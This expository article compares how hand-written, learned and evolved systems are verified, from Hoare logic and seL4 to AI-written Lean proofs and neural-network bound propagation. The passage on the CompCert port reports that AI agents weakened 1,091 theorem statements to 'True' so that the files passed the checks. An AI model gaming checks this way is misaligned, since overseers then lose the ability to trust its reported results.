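# Verifying explicitly engineered, learned and biologically inspired systems

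## What it means to verify a system, and how systems get their behaviour

In engineering and computer science, verification means showing that a system does what its specification requires. Engineers verify aircraft controls, railway signals, medical pumps and operating systems. For most of the history of computing, they verified software whose behaviour a person had written out line by line. Many systems now get their behaviour in other ways. Language models learn theirs from data, and some circuits and robot controllers come from artificial evolution or copy the wiring of an animal's nervous system. People disagree about which of these systems to trust where a failure could kill someone, and about what evidence would justify that trust.

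### Correctness, verification and validation

A system is correct only relative to a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, a thermostat program might switch the heater on below 19 °C, switch it off above 21 °C, and leave it as it is in between. This program meets the requirement that the heater is never on while the sensor reads above 21 °C, but it violates the requirement that the heater is on whenever the sensor reads below 20 °C, because the heater stays off in a room cooling through 19.5 °C.

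A description becomes a specification through the way people use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives Turner's account of the difference, in which people correct a model when it does not match the thing it describes, but correct a system when it does not match its specification. In Turner's phrase, a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Turner admits that this is an idealisation. Engineers also revise specifications, for instance when they discover that the text does not capture what the client wanted.

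Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification is the one people need. Barry Boehm put the distinction in 1984 as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation, as quoted in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* ties verification tests to the approved requirements and validation tests to realistic conditions and typical users. A thermostat can pass every verification test and still leave a house cold if the specification doesn't say where to mount the sensor and someone mounts it above a radiator.

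### Three kinds of system

The thermostat program is an explicitly engineered system: an author has written its behaviour down as rules, code or tables.

A learned system gets its behaviour from parameters that a training algorithm fits to data or reward. For example, the designers of an image classifier that tells dogs from cats choose an arrangement of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds some constants and applies a simple function, but they don't choose the numbers. The training algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the numbers to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the answers are. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a complex network has millions or billions of these numbers and training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even a network with zero loss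 on its training photographs could still misclassify new ones.

The classifier is also much harder to specify than the thermostat. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to state mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. People can state narrower properties, such as local robustness and a form of fairness. Local robustness means that no small change to a given image changes the answer. The fairness property means that two loan applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical task in the yearly contest for network verifiers: one classifier of handwritten digits, one image, a limit on how far the image may change,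 and a time limit. When someone calls a classifier "verified", they nearly always mean that it has a property of this sort, not that it recognises dogs correctly.

A biologically inspired system has a structure that evolved, or that someone copied from a nervous system or another living system. For example, an engineer who wants a circuit that distinguishes a high tone from a low one can have a computer generate random wirings for a chip, score each on the task, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat for many generations. The final circuit may do the job well, although nobody designed its wiring and an electronics engineer may recognise little in it.

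### Form and origin

These kinds of system overlap. Most neural networks are learned, and their inventors also modelled them loosely on neurons. An engineer can also design a brain-like circuit by hand, without any learning or evolution. In a spiking circuit, for example, units exchange brief pulses much as nerve cells do. If the engineer sets a unit's threshold so that one pulse can't trigger it but two together can, the unit computes a logical AND.

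Bollig gives a neat pair of examples: two networks of exactly the same shape, with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In one of them the weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and the network computes

output = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

In the other network, the weights are numbers like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what the network computes. Someone could have written the tidy weights by hand, and the network would still be a neural network.

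Ordinary software now shows the same split, because language models, which are learned systems, write explicit code. Danial (2026), in *TrustedCode*, cites reports that AI generates about 30% of Python contributions to GitHub, the code-hosting site. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a collection of proof-checking programs for which AI agents wrote every proof and every line of code, while humans reviewed only the specifications.

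Arguments about trust often confuse an artefact's form with its origin. The origin may be a reason to check more carefully, but the form determines which checks are possible. A proof about a sorting routine is equally valid whoever wrote the routine, and a network with hand-picked weights requires the same tools as a trained one.

### Four sources of confidence

NASA recognises four methods of verification: analysis, demonstration, inspection and test. A slightly different division works better for comparing written, learned and evolved systems: proof, testing, inspection and operating history. Proof is the strictest kind of analysis, and testing covers both demonstration and test, since both involve running the system. NASA gives operating history only a small role, by allowing analysis to include similarity to a "heritage product".

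A proof can cover every input, even when there are infinitely many. For example, a short proof shows that Bollig's tidy network computes the larger of its two inputs. The last two terms of the formula add up to x₂, whatever the sign of x₂. The remaining term is x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is the larger input and 0 otherwise, so the output is x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second. Formal verification is an argument of this kind, usually carried out by machine, for every input or state that the specification covers. However, its conclusion is about a mathematical object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fetzer objected in 1988 that deduction can show a program to be correct but cannot show that the physical machine running it will behave correctly, since hardware can malfunction.

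Testing does run the physical machine, but only on the inputs someone chose. Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that programs have far too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness, so testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Bollig's untidy network looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the tidy one on the three examples Bollig lists, which all have positive inputs: it returns about 3.05 for 3 and 2, about 9.03 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. For −5 and −3, however, all three hidden units output zero, so the network returns 0.07 when the right answer is −3.

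In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne points out an exception to Dijkstra's rule. If the set of inputs is finite, trying all of them proves correctness. A thermostat with 256 possible sensor readings and a heater that starts either on or off has 512 cases, which a computer can test in an instant. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, too many to test them all. Testing a system that takes such images on a representative sample gives an estimate of its error rate. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, while safety standards aim for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems.

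Inspection means that a person examines the product or its design. In NASA's example, an inspector checks that a safety pin has the required red "Remove Before Flight" flag. Inspection can also reveal a fault that no one thought to rule out in the specification, which a proof or a test against that specification would miss. It works only if the inspector can connect what they see with what the system will do. Anyone can do that for two thermostat rules, but the National Academies judge it impossible to find errors in large networks, or gaps in what their training data covered, by looking at the internals.

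Operating history is the record of what happened in service. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person would fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Operating history covers more than any other source of confidence because it reflects the combined effects of hardware, weather, crews and mistakes in the specification. But gathering it requires exposing people to the risk, and it applies only to the design and conditions that produced it. A thousand hours without failure are also weak evidence about a fault that appears once in a million hours.

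### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

People rarely carry out long proofs by hand and instead rely on verifiers, programs that take a system and a property and return "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A program that always returns "unknown" is therefore sound, but useless. A verifier that is both sound and complete will, given enough time, determine whether any property of the kind it accepts is true.

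A complete verifier may need more time than is available. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of a leading complete verifier on six image classifiers. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the questions about one network. Philipp deliberately gives up completeness. The checkers may reject a valid proof, which reduces coverage somewhat, but they must never accept an invalid one.

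Verifiers are software, so a sound method can have an unsound implementation. To catch such errors, one benchmark in the VNN-COMP contest, created by Edoardo Manino, turns 100 random logic formulas into the weights of 100 networks, so that the organisers know the right verdict for each in advance. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and in five solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints). One checker, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read −010 as −8 and accepted a proof of a contradiction where none existed.

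If a verifier needs verifying, then so does whatever verifies it, seemingly without end. Arkoudas and Bringsjord gave the usual answer in 2007, which is to have a large program find the proof and a small one check it, because people can examine a small program closely. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean work this way, using a small trusted program to check each step of a proof.

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. The best-documented example is that of seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's C code follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. On some processors the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because an automatic tool now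 checks its output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. A trusted base can shrink, but it always includes some assumption about the physical world. For example, the seL4 proof no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound about a neural network as an exact mathematical function and still be wrong about the same network in use, where rounding and the order of operations alter the results. For every kind of system, the trusted base also includes the specification. Philipp can restrict the agents' ability to alter a specification after review, but cannot prove that it was adequate.

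### Five positions and three questions

Advocates of explicit design hold that critical behaviour should exist as rules, code or tables, because people can then specify it, read it and prove things about it. Researchers who verify trained networks reply that a finished network is a fixed mathematical function, so training does not rule out proof. A third camp would trust whatever performs best in representative tests and in service, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Those who copy biology argue that evolution and nervous systems have already solved hard problems of control in an unpredictable world, and that engineers can borrow the solutions and check the results afterwards. A fifth camp would combine the approaches by using a learned part for what nobody can write rules for and surrounding it with a small part that people can prove correct.

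These camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether anyone can trust the specification and the world model, which is the mathematical description of a system's surroundings that a proof assumes. The second is whether a system's size or obscurity makes proof infeasible. The third, which regulators have to decide, is what evidence to accept before a system goes into service.

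## The case for explicit design

The argument for writing critical behaviour down as rules, code or tables is much older than today's neural networks. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser summarised it as a "common view" in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. On this view, anyone can gain some confidence in a system by testing it from outside, but people who can also see how it works can use further methods, including proof. However, Muehlhauser writes that "many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent".

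### Inscrutable methods and known parts

Muehlhauser quotes several writers on how hard it is to understand learned and evolved systems. Whitby thought in 1996 that the safety problems of older AI, such as search programs and hand-written knowledge bases, were trivial compared with those of neural networks and genetic algorithms. People can test a system of the newer kind on many cases and see that it works, but they will typically never know exactly how, and Whitby called such software "inscrutable". Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it might be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a judgement, but that an auditor could do so for a learned decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. According to Mitchell, evolved programs often contain many irrelevant pieces, and it is sometimes almost impossible to find the working part by hand.

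Nusser, writing about safety-related systems in 2009, said that experts distrust neural networks, even ones that are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that the networks will do well on every possible input.

The positive case for explicit design is that designers can build a system from parts whose purposes they know, and then prove that each part does its job. Distrust of opaque methods is not enough to justify trust in explicit ones. Fox and Das came close to making this argument in 2000, when they urged AI designers to ask of their systems not only "do they work?" but also "do they work for good reasons?" Fox had earlier compared AI with older branches of engineering, whose design theories are strong enough to let engineers predict how a product will fail before anyone builds it.

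Galliers made a similar case in 1988 for describing software agents in logical axioms. Readers can examine each axiom, look for contradictions and work out what follows. Curiously, Galliers was contrasting logic with ordinary computer code, not with neural networks. In ordinary code, an agent's properties often depend on the entire program, and nobody can isolate the effect of any one piece. So it isn't enough for an author to have written the behaviour down. Each part also needs a precise statement of what it requires from the rest of the system and what it delivers in return. (Muehlhauser also asked whether logical systems would keep their advantage at 100,000 rules.)

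### Hoare logic

Tony Hoare published a logic for such statements in 1969. Its basic unit, the Hoare triple, has the form {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of a program, P is a precondition and Q is a postcondition. The triple is true if, whenever P holds before C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. Hoare gave a rule for each kind of program statement, so people could build a proof about a whole program from proofs about its pieces.

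Take a program that caps a number at 10:

if x ≤ 10 then y := x else y := 10

The postcondition to prove is that the output y is at most 10 for every x. Hoare's rule for "if" requires proving the postcondition separately for each branch, assuming the test was true in one and false in the other. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition. For y := x, replacing y with x in y ≤ 10 gives x ≤ 10, which must hold before the assignment.

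- If x ≤ 10, the program runs y := x. The postcondition requires x ≤ 10, which is the assumption of this case.
- If x > 10, the program runs y := 10. The postcondition requires 10 ≤ 10, which is true.

Every number falls into one of these cases, so the property holds for every x. But a program that always outputs 0 has the same property. A fuller specification would require the output to be the smaller of x and 10, and checking the same two cases proves that too.

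Loops are harder, because a loop may run any number of times and a proof can't treat each number as a separate case. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For example, this program finds the remainder when a whole number x, zero or greater, is divided by 3,329:

r := x; while r ≥ 3329 do r := r − 3329

A suitable invariant is that r is at least 0 and differs from x by a multiple of 3,329. It holds at the start, when r equals x. Each pass preserves it, since the loop subtracts 3,329 only when r is at least that large. When the loop ends, the test has failed, so r is also below 3,329. Only the remainder meets all these conditions. A Hoare triple applies only if the program finishes, so termination needs a separate proof. The loop must stop because r shrinks by 3,329 on every pass and can't go below zero.

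Much of the effort in a proof goes into finding invariants, which takes insight that for decades had to come from people. Checking an invariant once it has been found is routine.

The number 3,329 comes from ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, whose arithmetic consists largely of such remainders. Production code uses a faster function instead of the slow loop, and Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits of the product to get a quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671.

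The function's precondition is that x is less than 6,658, which is twice 3,329. The theorem is that, under this precondition, the function runs without failing and returns the remainder. Lean steps through the code and reduces the theorem to three arithmetic facts, which an automatic procedure proves: the second multiplication fits in 64 bits, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the result is correct. Without the precondition, x could exceed about 14 trillion, and the first multiplication would overflow. Lean then stores the theorem, so a proof about any code that calls the function can treat it as a known part, without examining its code. That proof only has to show that the x passed to the function is below 6,658.

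### Model checking and refinement

Hoare's rules suit programs that compute a result and stop. Railway signals and communication protocols run indefinitely, and many of their failures come from events happening in an unlucky order. Engineers often use model checking for these systems. They describe the system as a finite set of states with steps between them, and a computer visits every state the system can reach.

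Suppose two trains share a stretch of single track. Each train is away, waiting or on the track, which makes nine possible states. A waiting train may enter only if the other one isn't on the track. The model checker starts with both trains away, lists every state reachable in one step, then in two, and continues until it finds no new states. It reaches every state except the one with both trains on the track, which amounts to a proof that this design can't cause a collision.

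Now suppose that a train reads the signal and enters a moment later. Each train has a fourth state, "cleared", for the time in between. The model checker finds a sequence of steps that lets both trains in: both trains wait, train A reads a clear signal, train B reads a clear signal, A enters, B enters. It prints this sequence, so the designer can see what to repair.

The method's weakness is that the number of possible states multiplies with each component added. Ten trains with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and forty have more than 10¹⁹. Modern model checkers can handle larger systems by using logical formulas to represent many states at once. Hardware companies use such methods heavily, especially since a division error in Intel's Pentium chip, the FDIV bug, cost the company about $500 million. Even so, someone usually has to simplify a large system before a model checker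 can handle it, and a proof about the simplified version is useful only if the real system behaves the same way.

Refinement deals with that gap. A detailed system refines an abstract one if the abstract system can do everything the detailed one can. So if trains never collide in the abstract system, they never collide in the detailed one either. The usual proof is a simulation. Someone chooses an abstract state to match each detailed state, then shows that the starting states match and that whenever the detailed system takes a step, the abstract system can reach the new matching state in zero or more steps.

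The design with the delayed entry doesn't refine the simple one, because it can put both trains on the track. One repair is to reserve the track in the same step as reading the signal, so that a train can't become cleared while the other is cleared or on the track. The designer can then match "cleared" in the repaired design with "on the track" in the simple one. Becoming cleared matches entering the track, and driving onto the track matches no step in the simple design. So the repaired design is safe, and the designer doesn't have to search its states again.

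Refinements also chain together. If a program refines a design and the design refines a specification, the program refines the specification. Engineers can therefore go from a short statement of purpose to thousands of lines of code in manageable steps.

### seL4 and CompCert

Klein and colleagues proved the seL4 kernel correct in two such steps. Their abstract specification describes what each operation achieves but not how. For example, its scheduler may choose any ready program to run next. An executable specification fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them with pointers and machine words. Klein and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Among other things, this rules out buffer overflows and null-pointer crashes, because neither can happen in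 the abstract specification.

The C code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team also made concessions in the design, such as keeping interrupts off nearly all the time so that the proof rarely has to cover another event arriving halfway through an operation. Someone who writes a system from scratch is free to make such choices.

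CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can turn correct C into an incorrect program, so a proof about the C code applies to the compiled program only if the translation is correct. CompCert compiles in a series of passes, each of which changes the program a little and has its own simulation proof. These proofs combine into one theorem about the whole series. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the theorem guarantees that whenever compilation succeeds, the C program permits everything the compiled program observably does. The guarantee does not hold if the C program does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem also does not cover parsing the C text beforehand or assembling and linking afterward.

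The first verified version had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, and took about three person-years over five years. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that 14% of those lines were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages involved and 76% were proof. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler, far fewer than seL4 needed, perhaps partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, whereas Klein's team had to reason about C.

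In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested whether the compiler these theorems describe really had fewer bugs. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in output. Over three years they found more than 325 bugs that the compilers' developers hadn't known about. Every compiler they tested, including the widely used GCC and LLVM, at some point crashed or silently produced wrong code from a valid program.

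Yang and colleagues also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but only in parts that Leroy's proof didn't cover. They found none in its optimising middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had errors. After Leroy fixed the unproved parts, they tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding another case of wrong code.

CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places for bugs, and comparing it with them may overstate the benefit of proof. Comparing the proved and unproved code within CompCert is more convincing. The same project produced both, the same tool tested both, and the wrong-code bugs were in the unproved code. This is probably the best evidence that explicit design with proof delivers what its advocates promise, at least for programs whose specifications people can write down.

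### What proofs cost when AI writes them

For decades, the standard objection to formal methods was that hardly anyone could afford them. Bowen and Hinchey pointed out in 1995, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that formal methods had been applied to only about a tenth of CICS, IBM's system for processing business transactions, although people often cited CICS as a major success for the approach. They advised making development "as formal as possible, but not more formal". Few companies would have disagreed if the work took as much effort as seL4, which required 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code.

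AI agents now write most of the proof in several large projects, and nobody has to trust them because a proof assistant checks their work. One proof assistant, Lean, checks proofs with a small program called its kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. In November 2026 Lean checked an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis of about 17 million lines, far more than any person could read.

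*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind and Google proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. People guide one AI agent in writing the specification in Lean, and then approve it. A team of other agents searches for proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification, so an agent can't succeed by proving something easier.

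The properties include forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals the current keys from reading earlier messages, and post-compromise security. The latter makes a conversation private again, but only once the attacker has lost access to the device, as Libnanews points out.

The proofs are about the compiled program, in the instructions that a 64-bit Arm processor executes, so the team needed a mathematical model of those instructions but didn't have to trust a compiler. As a result, the proof is very long, with about 6.5 million lines of Lean written by the agents. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* attributes about 1.2 million of these to the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million to the behaviour of the machine instructions. (The summary of the company's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s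 Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million.) Nobody has to read the proof, but it depends on someone correctly writing about 26,000 trusted lines of specification and processor model, or one for every 250 lines of proof.

The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes Kohli and Chaudhuri as saying that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. Signal's earlier verification work made the analysis faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. As part of that earlier work, Cryspen helped Signal's developers set up proofs for new code while they were still writing it, as described in its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. Google hasn't disclosed the project's cost, so the saving in calendar time is clearer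 than the saving in money.

A proof gives little assurance if the same theorem would also hold for broken code. To check this, the team reintroduced two bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, into test versions of the program. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the system proved that each bug violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a proof, which could also mean that the agents had missed a valid one. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both in advance. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a press report that the project found no new vulnerabilities in the code it examined.

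The result covers much less than the Signal app. The team verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people, and left out key generation. The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptographic functions are strong, and for the messages themselves they cover only attackers with ordinary computers. EconoTimes reports a separate proof that an attacker with a future quantum computer couldn't learn the secret from the opening handshake, but this proof is symbolic, meaning it assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key. Tom's Hardware notes that a proof of this sort probably wouldn't detect code added elsewhere in the app to copy users' messages.

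Most of the team's effort went into specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," the researchers wrote.

Ho and colleagues show more clearly how the effort of verification has changed over time. They verify parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. Their Lean development has 237,000 lines for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines of Lean per line of code. That ratio is only moderately lower than seL4's 23, but the time people spend producing those lines has fallen much more. One early component, which multiplies polynomials quickly for ML-KEM, took the team about six months. A whole additional algorithm now takes an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review, including formalising the standard and writing the code. Ho and colleagues decline to turn this into a productivity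 figure because their tools and the agents both improved during the project.

Their approach also makes verified software easier to maintain. Maintenance used to take a lot of work, as building the software did, because companies change their code all the time and each change can break a proof. Agents now do much of the repair. However, Ho and colleagues have to trust more than the Signal team does, including the Rust compiler and the translation into Lean. They also prove only that the results are correct, so an attacker might still learn a key by measuring how long the code takes to run. SymCrypt's developers rely on testing to guard against that.

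Agents don't always succeed. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built at Amazon around an off-the-shelf model, Anthropic's Fable 5. It proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements in a benchmark drawn from industrial software. For a harder test, the team had an agent solve programming puzzles in Rust and translated the solutions with Aeneas. Given half an hour for each of 2,000 statements about these short programs, the prover succeeded on 1,054. Proofs about real code have to deal with overflow, loops and changes to stored data, while proofs about mathematical functions do not. Some of the other 946 statements may be false, because the team also asked for claims that should fail, such as bounds that are off by one.

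Wang and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to rebuild an existing proof, moving CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The source files contained 149,038 lines of Rocq. One expert directed many agents in parallel, and they proved all 4,908 statements on their list. The expert intervened 1,071 times, mostly to organise the work, and gave technical direction only three times. Rebuilding a proof is easier than inventing one, so six weeks isn't a fair comparison with the original three person-years.

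Wang and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours each to improve the Lean and Rocq versions. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, and programs compiled with the improved Rocq version ran in 2.3% less. The correctness theorem still held for both. Each version had only one attempt, so the gap between them may be partly luck. But both results count against the old assumption that a compiler must stay simple, and therefore produce slow code, to remain verified.

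The port also came close to a serious mistake. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements before most of the proofs, and in 1,091 cases they reduced the statement to "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" whatever the compiler does, so the translated files built without errors. Philipp warns that AI agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can produce verified software. Wang and colleagues caught the empty theorems by having other agents compare every statement with the Rocq original, but a team writing a new compiler would have had no original to compare with.

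## The case for proving properties of trained networks

Researchers who verify trained networks argue that a finished network is a fixed formula, so people can prove theorems about it even if nobody understands how it works. Bollig argues that a network, like a program, follows a precise sequence of instructions, so formal methods also apply to it in principle.

Nusser thought in 2009 that nobody could feasibly prove that a network will do well on every possible input. That same year, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella showed how to prove a weaker property, that the network's output stays within a stated range for every possible input. In the 2014 interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Muehlhauser asked Tacchella how the method worked.

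### Intervals and refinement

Tacchella started by observing that a trained network is "just a mathematical function". The networks in the 2009 work had one hidden layer of units that applied smooth curves such as the logistic function. According to Tacchella, a logic that handled such curves directly would be undecidable, meaning no program could settle every question in it. Pulina and Tacchella therefore proved properties of a simpler approximation of the network.

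The approximation takes an interval of inputs and returns an interval that contains every output the network could give for them. If the output interval lies inside the safe range, the network is safe. If it doesn't, the method returns an interval of inputs as a suspected counterexample, and the real network is run on inputs from that interval. If any output falls outside the safe range, the network is faulty. Otherwise, the counterexample was "spurious", an artefact of a coarse approximation, and the method starts again with a finer one.

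A network with a single hidden unit is enough to see how this goes:

y = x − ReLU(x − 10)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. It is very commonly used as the simple function inside a network's layers, and is the easiest to verify. For x from 0 to 20, this network outputs the smaller of x and 10, like the program in the previous section that caps a number at 10. The property to prove is again that y is at most 10.

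Interval arithmetic goes through the formula one operation at a time. Since x lies between 0 and 20, x − 10 lies between −10 and 10, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 10. Subtracting that from x gives a y between −10 and 20. The bound y ≤ 20 is true but too weak to prove the property. Intervals record the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on each other, so the bound combines x = 20 with a ReLU of 0, even though the ReLU is 10 when x is 20.

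Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bound. For x between 10 and 11, the ReLU is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 11. Pieces a tenth as wide give y ≤ 10.1. But the bound always exceeds 10 by the width of a piece, so plain intervals can never prove y ≤ 10. Tacchella conceded that an endless series of spurious counterexamples is always possible, though in practice a reasonable number of refinements was often enough. In this example, it would be enough if y ≤ 10.1 were acceptable.

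Muehlhauser also asked whether such proofs make a network more transparent. Tacchella answered that they don't reveal which neuron implements which rule, but engineers can see from the counterexamples where the network fails and collect more data around those points. Pulina and Tacchella also had a procedure that automatically retrained a faulty network on what the verifier found. Such retraining risks overfitting, where a network fits a few examples at the expense of the rest, but Tacchella said this never happened in their experiments.

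### Constraint solving

A ReLU has only two modes, and splitting on them proves the property exactly:

- If x ≤ 10, the ReLU is 0, so y = x, which is at most 10.
- If x ≥ 10, the ReLU is x − 10, so y = x − (x − 10) = 10.

Hoare's rule for "if" required the same argument for the capped-output program. Within each mode, the network is a linear formula, and questions in linear arithmetic are decidable, so a verifier for ReLU networks can be both sound and complete.

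Useful networks have too many cases to check individually. A network with 30 ReLUs has more than a billion combinations of modes, and useful networks have thousands of ReLUs. In 2017, Katz, Barrett, Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer published Reluplex, an algorithm that delays splitting into cases for as long as possible. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for a counterexample. In the example, it looks for an x from 0 to 20 that gives a y above 10. Let z = x − 10 and r = ReLU(z), so that y = x − r. All the constraints are linear except r = ReLU(z). Reluplex first ignores that constraint and solves the rest with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex might return x = 20, z = 10, r = 0 and y = 20. This violates the ReLU constraint, so Reluplex changes r to 10, but then y falls to 10, which is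 not above 10. The algorithm keeps making such repairs, and if the same ReLU constraint keeps being violated, it checks that ReLU's two modes separately. Here both modes contradict y > 10, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

Training would hardly ever produce a weight of exactly 1 and a threshold of exactly 10. Suppose it produced this instead:

y = x − 0.98 · ReLU(x − 10.1)

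Averaged over all inputs from 0 to 20, the output is wrong by only about 0.1, so such a network would pass many tests. A constraint solver given the same query as before can return x = 20. The ReLU is then 9.9, and y = 20 − 9.702 = 10.298. Anyone can check this with a calculator, without having to trust the solver. Every x above 10 violates the property. The engineer can train the network further or, if 10.3 is good enough, prove y ≤ 10.3.

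### Bound propagation with adjustable slopes

The verifiers that now do best on large networks rely more on better bounds than on cleverer case splits. Their core is CROWN, a family of methods that bound each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers and so keep track of how its output depends on the input. As LeCates and Wu explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. If z is positive, ReLU(z) is z, which is at least αz; otherwise, ReLU(z) is 0 and αz is at most 0.

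The example network subtracts its ReLU, so a lower bound on the ReLU gives an upper bound on y:

y ≤ x − α(x − 10) = (1 − α)x + 10α

The right side is largest at x = 20, where it equals 20 − 10α. With α = 0, which amounts to ReLU(z) ≥ 0, the bound is 20, no better than intervals. With α = 1, or ReLU(z) ≥ z, x cancels out and the bound is exactly 10, which proves the property without a case split.

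A lower bound on y requires an upper bound on the ReLU. CROWN uses the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of its range, which are 0 at z = −10 and 10 at z = 10. This line is (z + 10)/2, which equals x/2. Therefore y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never below 0. Interval bounds gave only y ≥ −10.

The original CROWN chooses α by a rule of thumb. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. In the example, the bound is 15 at α = 0.5 and falls by 1 with each further increase of 0.1, so gradient descent raises α until it reaches 1. Every permitted slope gives a true bound, so a bad choice can stop the verifier from proving a property but, rounding errors aside, can't make it prove a false one.

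For the imperfectly trained network, the bound is 20 − 9.702α, and the best slope gives 10.298, the network's true maximum. The same calculation therefore proves y ≤ 10.3 but not y ≤ 10.

In a network with many layers, the verifier first runs plain intervals through the whole network. Some ReLUs have inputs that are always positive or always negative, so they are linear over the inputs in question and need no approximation. The verifier then works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds until only the network's inputs remain. For an image classifier, the verifier bounds the difference between two scores. If the dog score minus the cat score stays positive for every permitted change to the image, no such change can turn the answer from dog to cat.

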